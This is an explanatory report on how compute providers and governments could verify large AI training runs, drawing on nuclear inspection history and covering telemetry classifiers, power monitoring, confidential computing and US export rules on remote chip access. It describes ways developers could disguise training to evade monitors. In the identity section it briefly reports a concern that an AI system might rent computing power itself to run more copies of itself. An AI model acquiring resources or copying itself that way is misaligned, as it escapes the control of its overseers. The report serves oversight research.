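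Accounting works well for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kg a year. A measurement uncertainty of 1% would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculated. Officials attributed most of the difference to waste and radioactive decay. The accounts alone could not have ruled out theft, which is why the agency also relies on cameras and seals.

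Nuclear inspectors also match reports. When one country ships nuclear material to another, the IAEA can compare the sender's report with the receiver's. Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 and did not declare it. Iran acknowledged the import in 2003, after China had confirmed it to the agency.

Samples can expose a false declaration too. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors collected at the site indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had no power to resolve the discrepancy.

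### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the inspectors found all the declared fuel in place. At the time, Iraq was secretly preparing to extract the uranium from that fuel for a bomb. The war that began in January 1991 interrupted the work.

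After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, including access to undeclared sites. Helped by tips from a defector and intelligence from governments, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near those the inspectors had been visiting. Iraq had also built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya and supplied its electricity by underground cable, so the site did not look like a large user of power.

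The earlier routine inspections had failed because they were designed to check only whether the declared material was still at the declared places, and it was. The IAEA had a right to request special inspections elsewhere, but without outside information it had little reason to do so.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that a state can choose to accept. It broadened the declarations and the inspections.

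| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, research, factories that make enrichment equipment, exports of such equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors normally go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Also any place on a nuclear site, and other locations if they have questions about the declaration |
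| Notice for the additional visits | Not applicable | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit to the same site |
| Main question | Is the declared material still there? | Has the state left anything out? |

The additional information lets the IAEA look for inconsistencies. For example, a state that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but declares no enrichment plant would need to explain why. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium, and the agency studies satellite images and trade data.

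More than 140 states had brought the protocol into force by 2025. But the states with the most to hide can decline it or, as Iran did in 2021, stop applying it. Even where it applies, inspectors have to know roughly where to look.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also combines declarations with inspections. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Inspectors later found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and Syria amended its declaration many times. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectorate concluded that Syria had used sarin, a nerve gas, that April. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, but none had done so by then.

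### Inspecting a data centre

An inspector could start by applying the nuclear formula to chips. The provider's opening stock, plus deliveries, minus chips sold or scrapped, should equal the number in the building. This would be much more accurate than accounting for plutonium, because chips have serial numbers and do not get stuck in pipes. The inspector would catch a provider that had moved chips to a secret site or understated the size of its cluster.

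It would not catch misuse. To make a bomb, a state has to take plutonium away from its declared use, but a customer can run an undeclared training job on a chip without moving it. The inspector would therefore have to account for the chips' time as well:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − hours in declared jobs − idle hours

Suppose a cluster the size of Colossus 1 had 220,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. Over 90 days it would have 475 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 69 million of them, or 15%, if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. A provider that could not account for 15% of its chips' time could therefore have hosted an undeclared run of that size. To rule one out, its accounts would need to be considerably more accurate than that, and it would need to show that the chips it reported as idle were idle. In a cluster five times as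 large, the same run would use only 3% of the chip-hours.

A declared job with a false description would also pass this test, since the hours would add up. Inspectors would need to examine the work itself, just as nuclear inspectors take samples when weighing the material is not enough.

A government that inspected only the data centres on its list would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. To find others, it would need information from outside the data-centre industry, such as chip makers' sales records, requests for large grid connections and satellite images of cooling equipment. The 60 MW that 50,000 H100s would draw is difficult to hide, though a determined government can disguise a site's power supply, as Iraq did at Tarmiya. A private company would find hiding a site harder, because it has to buy its electricity and chips from businesses that could be required to report the sales.

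A national regulator would have powers over companies that the IAEA lacks over states. It could get a warrant, fine a provider that refused entry, or revoke the provider's licence. Those powers would end at the border, so checking a foreign data centre would require the host country's cooperation or a treaty.

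## What a compute provider can verify about a customer's work

A developer whose bill suggests a large training run can say that its chips ran inefficiently, or that half of them were answering users' requests. The provider cannot check either claim from the invoice alone, but it has other evidence because it runs the building, the power supply and the network, and often some of the software on each machine.

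Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers and read their privacy policies to learn what the providers already record. The table lists the possible checks from least to most intrusive.

| Check | Data it needs | Does the provider already hold the data? | Can the customer falsify the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: who the customer is | Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
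| Compute accounting: how much the customer used | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Workload classification: what kind of job it was | Power use, traffic between machines, activity of each chip | Mostly, though only some providers collect readings from individual chips | Partly, but the job then runs less efficiently |
| Detailed checks: what the job contained | The customer's code, data or model | No | Depends on the method |

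### Identity

A customer that rents thousands of chips has usually given the provider its legal name, tax number and bank details. The provider also logs each user's IP address, time zone, device and language. A determined impostor can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites already claimed to use AI to generate convincing photos of fake identity documents, and that forged business papers could follow.

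One proposal is for compute providers to borrow "enhanced due diligence" from banks for the few customers that rent enough chips to train a leading model. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns a company.

An identity check establishes who signed the contract, but not whether that company has let somebody else use the chips. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computing power on its own behalf, for example to run more copies of itself. They want providers to make sure every customer is a genuine legal entity.

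### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's chips performed. The basic formula is:

total OP = number of chips × peak OP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

A provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used, of what type, and for how long. It can then estimate the total computation by assuming a typical utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Heim and colleagues call the result a "theoretical" estimate.

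The same formula gives the number of chips that a customer would need to reach a threshold. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, on H100s that reach 34% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ OP/s:

- 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds.
- Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.64 × 10²¹ operations.
- The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (2.64 × 10²¹) ≈ 37,800 chips.

A footnote in Heim and colleagues' paper gives the number as around 60,000 H100s for the same total, time and utilisation, but does not give the speed per chip. That number would be right only if each chip had a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ OP/s, well below the H100's speed at 16-bit precision. A provider that examined only customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss one with 40,000, which could complete the run in 85 days. At 8-bit precision, where the H100 is about twice as fast, 19,000 chips would be enough.

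A provider can measure what the chips do instead of assuming a utilisation rate. AI accelerators have built-in counters that record how many instructions they carry out. The provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory and between machines, and how much power each machine draws. These "empirical" estimates can test the developer's first excuse. For example, a developer could not maintain that its chips ran at 25% of peak speed if the counters showed 40%.

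Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and run all the software themselves, so the provider has less reason to trust readings from the chips. The provider still controls the network and can measure the power supply. But power use is not proportional to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate its estimate of the work for each type of chip.

### Why rented capacity gives only an upper limit

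A customer with 37,800 H100s for 90 days can perform about 10²⁶ operations. It could use them all for one training run, for ten runs of 10²⁵ each, or for answering users' requests. The bill would be the same in each case, so the provider can infer from the total operations only the maximum size of any single job.

An upper limit on a customer's computation is useful for clearing that customer. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days cannot exceed 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit precision, even if the chips always run at peak speed. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations from the bill alone, unless the customer also uses chips elsewhere.

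A strict limit has to assume 100% utilisation, though. At that rate, about 12,900 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision, but no real training run is that efficient. A customer with 25,000 chips could reach the same total in that time by sustaining 51% of peak speed, which is more plausible. The provider would need measurements to tell whether the customer had done so.

Measured totals are upper limits too, because some of the operations may have belonged to another job. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate the customer's speed as well as its total. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days averages 1.3 × 10¹⁹ OP/s. A customer that works at that speed for a month and then leaves has performed only a third of the threshold number of operations, but its speed shows that it was working on the scale of a reportable run, which it may be finishing elsewhere.

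### Telling training from other work

The developer's second excuse is about the type of job. Workload classification means using outward signs to work out what a customer's chips are doing, without reading the code or data. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Chip use for inference depends more on when users send requests. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often already collect such readings to improve their services.

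Their main evidence that software can learn such patterns comes from the MIT SuperCloud, a research computing centre. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled by hand. The jobs used ten types of AI model, and seven sensors tracked each chip's activity, memory, temperature and power. Their best conventional program identified the model from a minute of readings 93% of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to just over 95% by summarizing each job from start to finish.

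This result is less relevant to a reporting duty than it sounds. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the software learned to distinguish types of model, such as image models and language models, but never had to distinguish training from inference or reportable runs from small ones.

Heim and colleagues give three further reasons for caution in applying the 95% figure to a commercial data centre. Researchers ran most of the jobs, probably with more uniform software and data than customers use. The tests covered few types and sizes of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when each error could lead to a false report to a regulator.

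The testing method may also have inflated the score. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 recordings, one per chip, and many jobs used several chips. They appear to have divided the recordings into training and test sets by chip rather than by job. The software could therefore have been trained on one chip's recording and tested on a nearly identical one from the same job.

### The tests of 2026

Newer experiments test directly whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. They took nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, and did not split any run's data between building and testing their classifier. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

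There is a physical reason for the success: training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. To answer a request, a model processes its input once, in a "forward pass". In training, the chips must also work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

The software did worse when the researchers disguised the training. In the hardest test, where the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the software, it detected between 43% and 87% of attempts of a kind that was new to it. When a job used several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a run of 10²⁶ operations uses tens of thousands.

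These results also assume that the readings are genuine. A provider that controls the host software can mostly ensure this when it monitors a tenant, but a government monitoring a provider cannot, since the provider could alter the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a partial remedy, inferring a chip's activity from how long it takes to complete small tasks and access its memory. These delays reveal patterns of use even when nobody trusts the chip's own counters.

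Two other studies measure electricity directly instead of using the chip's counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor to sample the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models new to their software.

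*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one power meter on a whole data centre could detect training, since putting a sensor on every chip would take a lot of equipment. The chips in a training run pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. This rhythm drifts when a slow or overheated chip delays the others. The paper's method tracks the drift with a technique from sonar that searches the noisy signal for the most likely path of a changing frequency.

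The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, whereas operators in the EU report one energy total a year.

A developer could hide training from the meter, but doing so would be expensive. The best disguise concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, though over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale trials, the disguise required 93–267% more computing power to train an equally good model. At that rate, the bill for a run that already occupies 38,000 chips for three months would at least roughly double.

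All the power readings in this study came from a computer simulation. The meter detects a cycle in power use rather than training itself, so Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar cycle would trigger it. Their results are encouraging, but a regulator could not rely on them until somebody had repeated the test on a large working cluster.

### How rare events produce false alarms

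When reportable jobs are rare, even accurate software can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a year, 20 of which are reportable, and its software misjudges 5% of the reportable jobs and 5% of the rest. It would flag 19 reportable jobs and 499 that are not.

| | Software flags the job | Software does not flag the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 19 | 1 | 20 |
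| Not reportable | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 518 alarms, or 3.7%, would be correct. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the software would catch almost all 20 reportable jobs but raise about 305 false alarms, so 6% of the alarms would be correct. In their experiment, 97% of the alarms were correct. The figures differ because more than 60% of their runs were training, whereas only 0.2% of the jobs in this example are reportable.

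False alarms add up when measurements are frequent. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at every data centre where no one was training anything. Kimpson and colleagues combine a day's recordings before raising an alarm, which lowers the rate to 0.1% for each run.

The simplest remedy is to screen jobs by their billing records first. If only 100 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips for long enough to reach the threshold, the software would need to examine only those. It would still catch 19 of the 20 reportable jobs and would wrongly flag 4 of the other 80, so more than four in five alarms would be correct.

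Heim and colleagues propose roughly the following sequence. The provider lists the clusters that could train a leading model, verifies who is renting them, and asks each customer to declare what it is doing. Software then compares the declaration with the readings, and staff look into any unclear cases. Staff can resolve a false alarm at that stage with a phone call, without involving the regulator.

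The provider and the regulator may still want different settings. The same software can be set to catch more training with more false alarms, or less training with fewer. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer the first setting and a provider, which does not want to accuse its own customers, to prefer the second. A law that required classification without fixing acceptable error rates would leave that choice to the provider.

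### Checking code and data without seeing them

A provider cannot tell from chip activity what data a developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Finding out requires examining the code, the data or the model. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give providers a general right to do this, and in the United States such a rule could also conflict with constitutional limits on compelled searches.

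Confidential computing may offer a way round this. It uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a program and its data from everyone else, including the owner of the machine. The H100 has one, as do many of the central processors that AMD and Intel make for data centres. A check would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the authority agree on a test program, and both can read its code beforehand.
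2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed statement identifying it. The signature uses a secret key stored in the chip.
3. The developer sends its model or data in encrypted form. Only the approved program on that chip can decrypt it.
4. The program runs the test and releases a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".
5. The chip signs the result, so the authority knows that it came from the approved program.

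The developer could use the method to prove that it ran a required safety test and what score the model got, or that it trained a model with certain code and data. The authority could keep its test questions secret in the same way, so that the developer could not train its model to pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Proving facts about a whole training run is harder, and researchers have done less work on it.

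A signed result confirms only what the program tested. If a developer disguised biological data, a program that searched for ordinary gene sequences would pass it. The developer could also prove facts about one job and omit another. To rule that out, the authority would need to know that the proven jobs accounted for all of the chips' time, so even this advanced check depends on compute accounting.

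The chips may not be secure enough either. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 people found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but not those in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

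The provider has the chips in its building, and physical access makes an attack easier. When Google DeepMind uses Google's chips, Google must prove its honesty with hardware in its own custody.

### Checks from outside the chip

Because of these weaknesses, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers equipment outside the AI chips. Network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between machines, and a secure computer could check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Power meters and other sensors could show how heavily the chips were being used.

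The authority could also check a training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of its model during training. It would then supply the data and code for a randomly chosen stretch of the run, along with the copy saved at the start of that stretch, to a secure cluster that both sides guard. The cluster would repeat the stretch and compare its result with the developer's next saved copy. If the two roughly matched, the developer's description of that stretch would probably be honest.

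This also measures how much computing the declared work needed. If the work should have taken 60% of the cluster's capacity, but the power meters suggest that the chips were busy 95% of the time, the developer would have to explain the other 35%.

A provider already controls the network and the power supply, so it could install much of this equipment more easily than an outside inspector. But the developer would want assurance that the taps were not being used to steal its model, and the authority that the provider had not tampered with them. The paper proposes that all sides inspect the designs and that the devices have no internet connection.

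*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that technical verification methods, whether on or off the chip, can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could begin sooner, but their success would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that model test results are authentic. Many of these methods would also work for domestic regulation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine several possible treaties. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, they made pessimistic assumptions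 about the technology and politics to make their conclusions more robust.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing companies' secrets. That is a reasonable research goal, but a law passed now would have to rely mainly on identity checks, billing records and imperfect classification.

### How a training threshold becomes less informative

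Even if a provider could do all of this perfectly and reported every training run above 10²⁶ operations, its reports would miss some capable models, because what a model can do depends on more than training computation.

A finished model often gives better answers if it uses more computation during inference, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that an ability which would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model did more work on each answer. A training run of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one, and neither threshold counts inference.

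A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, but its own training run may be far too small to report.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes both kinds of computation:

score = a × log(training OP) + b × log(inference OP)

The weights a and b reflect how much training and inference each contribute. With base-10 logarithms and both weights set to 1, a model with 10²⁴ operations of training and 10¹⁸ of inference would score 42, the same as one with 10²⁶ and 10¹⁶. The paper calls the measure imperfect. A provider would also find it awkward to apply, because the total inference on its machines depends on how many people use a model as well as on how much inference the model does for each of them. A popular chatbot could use more inference than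 a small team that uses a lot of compute on a few dangerous questions.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it uses much of the computation. A law should therefore state whether this computation counts towards the training total. If it does, the provider's software must recognize it as part of a training run.

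Disguised training may be difficult to recognize. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by mixing it with inference, software trained only on ordinary jobs recognized 52–60% of it. After they retrained the software on other disguises, it recognized at least 87%. Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference for legitimate reasons, so a provider would need examples of it from real customers to keep its software accurate.

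**Training across sites.** Reinforcement learning also lets chips exchange updates less often, which makes it easier to divide a run among distant data centres. Other methods have the same effect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet. The machines synchronized once every 38 minutes, compared with about once a second for the chips in an ordinary cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines. It is less clear whether developers can train the best models this way.

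Each site still trains continuously between exchanges, so each provider could in principle recognize its own part of the run as training, but it could not see the total. Rahman and Tajdari point out that adding up the parts works only if every provider classifies its own share correctly.

Heim and colleagues are less worried about the largest models. They argue that each new generation takes about ten times as much computation as the last, so if a threshold were set just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to stay below it. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations would have to be split into at least ten shares to keep each below 10²⁶, and few companies could supply even one. The argument doesn't apply to models just above the threshold, which a developer could split between two providers.

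Because better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of any given AI ability, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses doubt that governments can police a fixed amount of computation indefinitely. It suggests using verification to oversee the most capable new models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Providers would also have to keep their own tools up to date, because new algorithms and hardware change the patterns of power use and traffic that software uses to recognize training.

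## Export licences: when a provider must check the customer before serving it

A compute provider can more reliably establish who its customer is and how many chips the customer rents than what the customer runs on them. American export controls on AI chips depend mainly on the first two facts. A foreign data centre that wants advanced American chips may have to tell the US government about its customers, check who owns them, or get permission before serving them.

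A licence application contains much the same information as a report. But a company that files a report can go ahead with the deal, while a company that applies for a licence must wait for a decision and turn the customer away if the government refuses.

### The 2024 programme for approved data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, created the Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024. It extended an older scheme for trusted companies in China and India. Once the bureau had approved a data-centre operator, suppliers could ship it advanced chips without applying for a licence each time. Operators could seek approval for data centres in any country where such chips needed a licence, except countries under American arms embargoes, such as China.

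The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the process:

1. The operator applies. It lists its current and potential customers and its dealings with companies on American blacklists. It also describes its security and how much computing power each kind of use requires.
2. The operator's national government gives the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.
3. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides, and may attach conditions. For example, the operator may have to keep out anyone working for a blacklisted company, or limit the computing power it supplies to countries of concern.
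4. Before the first shipment, the operator certifies to its supplier how it will use the chips and that it will follow the rules.
5. Every six months, the operator reports to the bureau.

Each report had to cover, as appropriate, the chips in stock, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of current customers with a description of what each used. This went further than the January 2024 proposal for cloud firms, because an approved operator had to list American customers and small ones too.

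However, the report for January to June was not due until July 15, so officials might not learn of a 90-day training run that began on January 1 until more than three months after it ended. The operator also had to promptly report any important change to the facts in its application, and a very large new customer might have counted as such a change.

Operators had to let US officials review their records and visit their sites. A regulator's powers normally end at the border, but operators consented in advance to get the chips. Visiting officials could count the chips, compare the total with the reported stock and check the customer list against the bills. Operators could not transfer chips to anyone else in the country and could move them only between their own approved sites, so a missing chip would need an explanation.

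The bureau could change, suspend or revoke an approval. It did not penalise operators for staying out of the programme, and a rejected applicant could still receive chips under ordinary licences. The bureau expected only ten applications.

Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some finished AI models. According to a summary on JD Supra, it also split the data-centre programme into "universal" approvals for companies from a list of favoured countries and "national" approvals for most others. Under one exemption, a company would have had to notify the bureau before shipping chips equivalent to about 200 H100s. The Trump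 administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in, say, Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May guidance that this requirement applied worldwide if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. But the same company could rent H100s from a Japanese data centre without a licence.

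The difference went back to 2009, when the bureau issued an opinion that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. The customer received the results of calculations but no hardware, software or controlled technology. The bureau repeated this opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology before the November rule, describes renting as the "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

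The bureau did restrict remote use in some of its conditions for supplying chips. Approved operators in the 2024 programme could face limits on the computing power they supplied to countries of concern. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licences to sell H200-class chips to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can examine the chips, but American officials have few ways to find out how carefully a company in China checks its customers.

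### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains a broader rule that the bureau put into force on November 19, 2026, as section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

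The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The rule therefore covers ordinary AI chips and is not limited to machines more intelligent than people. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

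The restrictions apply to data centres "wherever located", because the test is where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes them as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries. Johnson also notes that the bureau issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment.

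The duty is tied to the chip, so it binds foreign operators as well as American ones, including the foreign subsidiaries that the January 2024 proposal seemed to leave out. It applies even to American chips built into foreign-made equipment. But it appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because it covers only exports and later movements or changes of use abroad. If so, a Chinese company could still rent chips in a Virginia data centre without a licence.

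### How much computing power counts as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export controls:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of OP/s × number of bits in each operation

At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8-bit precision it is twice as fast, but each operation has half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in the 2023 executive order's threshold for clusters.

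To get a total for several chips, an exporter adds up their individual scores, as a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile explains for licence applications. The threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

An operator can therefore supply up to 758 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. If a newer chip has twice the TPP, half as many will reach the threshold.

A cluster of 759 H100s is small for AI training. It would draw about 0.9 MW, and at 40% of peak speed it would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 order. But in less than four days it could perform 10²³ operations, which is more than it took to train the protein model AlphaFold 2. The export threshold is low enough to cover a Chinese developer of such a model if the developer rents its chips in one place.

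Operators can apply this threshold easily because TPP measures speed, not completed work. They can count the chips without estimating how efficiently the customer used them. But TPP doesn't measure how long the chips are used, so a customer that rents 1,000 chips for an afternoon has the same TPP as one that keeps them all year.

### A customer at a Japanese data centre

Suppose a Japanese company has 5,000 H100s in a data centre near Osaka, and a start-up in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 of them. The start-up's ultimate parent is an AI company in Beijing.

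1. The operator looks into who owns the start-up and discovers the parent.
2. It adds up the chips. At 15,824 each, 1,000 H100s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, which is over the threshold.
3. It applies to the bureau for a licence. The chips are already in Japan, and no Chinese customer was using them when they arrived, but serving one now changes their use, and the rule covers such changes.
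4. The bureau considers the application on its own merits, with no general policy of approval or refusal.
5. If the bureau refuses, the operator must turn the start-up away or rent it no more than 758 chips.

The third step extends the rule from selling chips to serving customers. Without it, an operator could import chips for Japanese customers and rent them to Chinese ones the following month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

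The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so the operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two connected buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether the bureau would treat them as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

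An operator might be able to supply 700 H100s from each of several unconnected sites without a licence, much as people split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. But a developer would find it hard to train one model across unconnected sites. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of two unrelated providers, neither of which would exceed the licence threshold, would face the same difficulty. This gap will matter more as training across distant sites improves.

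### What the operator has to find out

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which the export regulations define in much the same way as the January 2024 proposal did, so wilful blindness is no defence. The November rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. A data centre that does not check its customers therefore breaches its duty, whereas the CSAM statute does not require online companies to look for the material they must report.

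Due diligence must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the embargoed countries or Macau. This is broader than the licence test, which concerns only where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singaporean start-up that is 20% owned by a Chinese fund might not need a licence, but the operator would still have to find out about the fund.

The rule also covers "indirect" access to computing power. If the Osaka data centre rents chips to a reseller, the operator has to consider who the reseller's customers are. The cloud industry's earlier objection to revealing resellers' customer lists would apply here too.

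An operator that relies on the rule's main exception needs to know what the customer is using the chips for, as well as who the customer is. The exception removes the need for a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s and tells the operator that it will use them all for recommendations. The operator can check the company's owners in public registers and count the chips itself, but it can't test the claim about recommendations without evidence of what the chips are doing.

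That evidence is hard to get. Software that only distinguishes training from other work is not enough, because recommender systems also require training. Operators will probably ask for a signed statement and look for activity that does not fit it. A customer could still describe most of its work honestly and train a language model on the remaining chips.

Operators that were supplying more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by that date, not just have applied for it, so whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how quickly the bureau decides. The threat is serious for a company that plans to buy each new generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

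An operator that applies for a licence tells officials about the customer in advance. If an operator does not apply, officials cannot tell whether it has no Chinese customers, keeps them below the threshold or never checked. The half-yearly customer lists in the 2024 programme were useful here because an approved operator had to file one even when it had nothing unusual to disclose.

### A report that replaces a licence

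The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. The bureau believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert the chips. Johnson links this concern to reports on Megaspeed, a company that made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

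Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports as required, while a Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the company that files the report is the one that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. For example, if a server manufacturer ships them to Microsoft, the manufacturer reports. A cloud company that ships its own equipment abroad would be the exporter, so it would report on itself.

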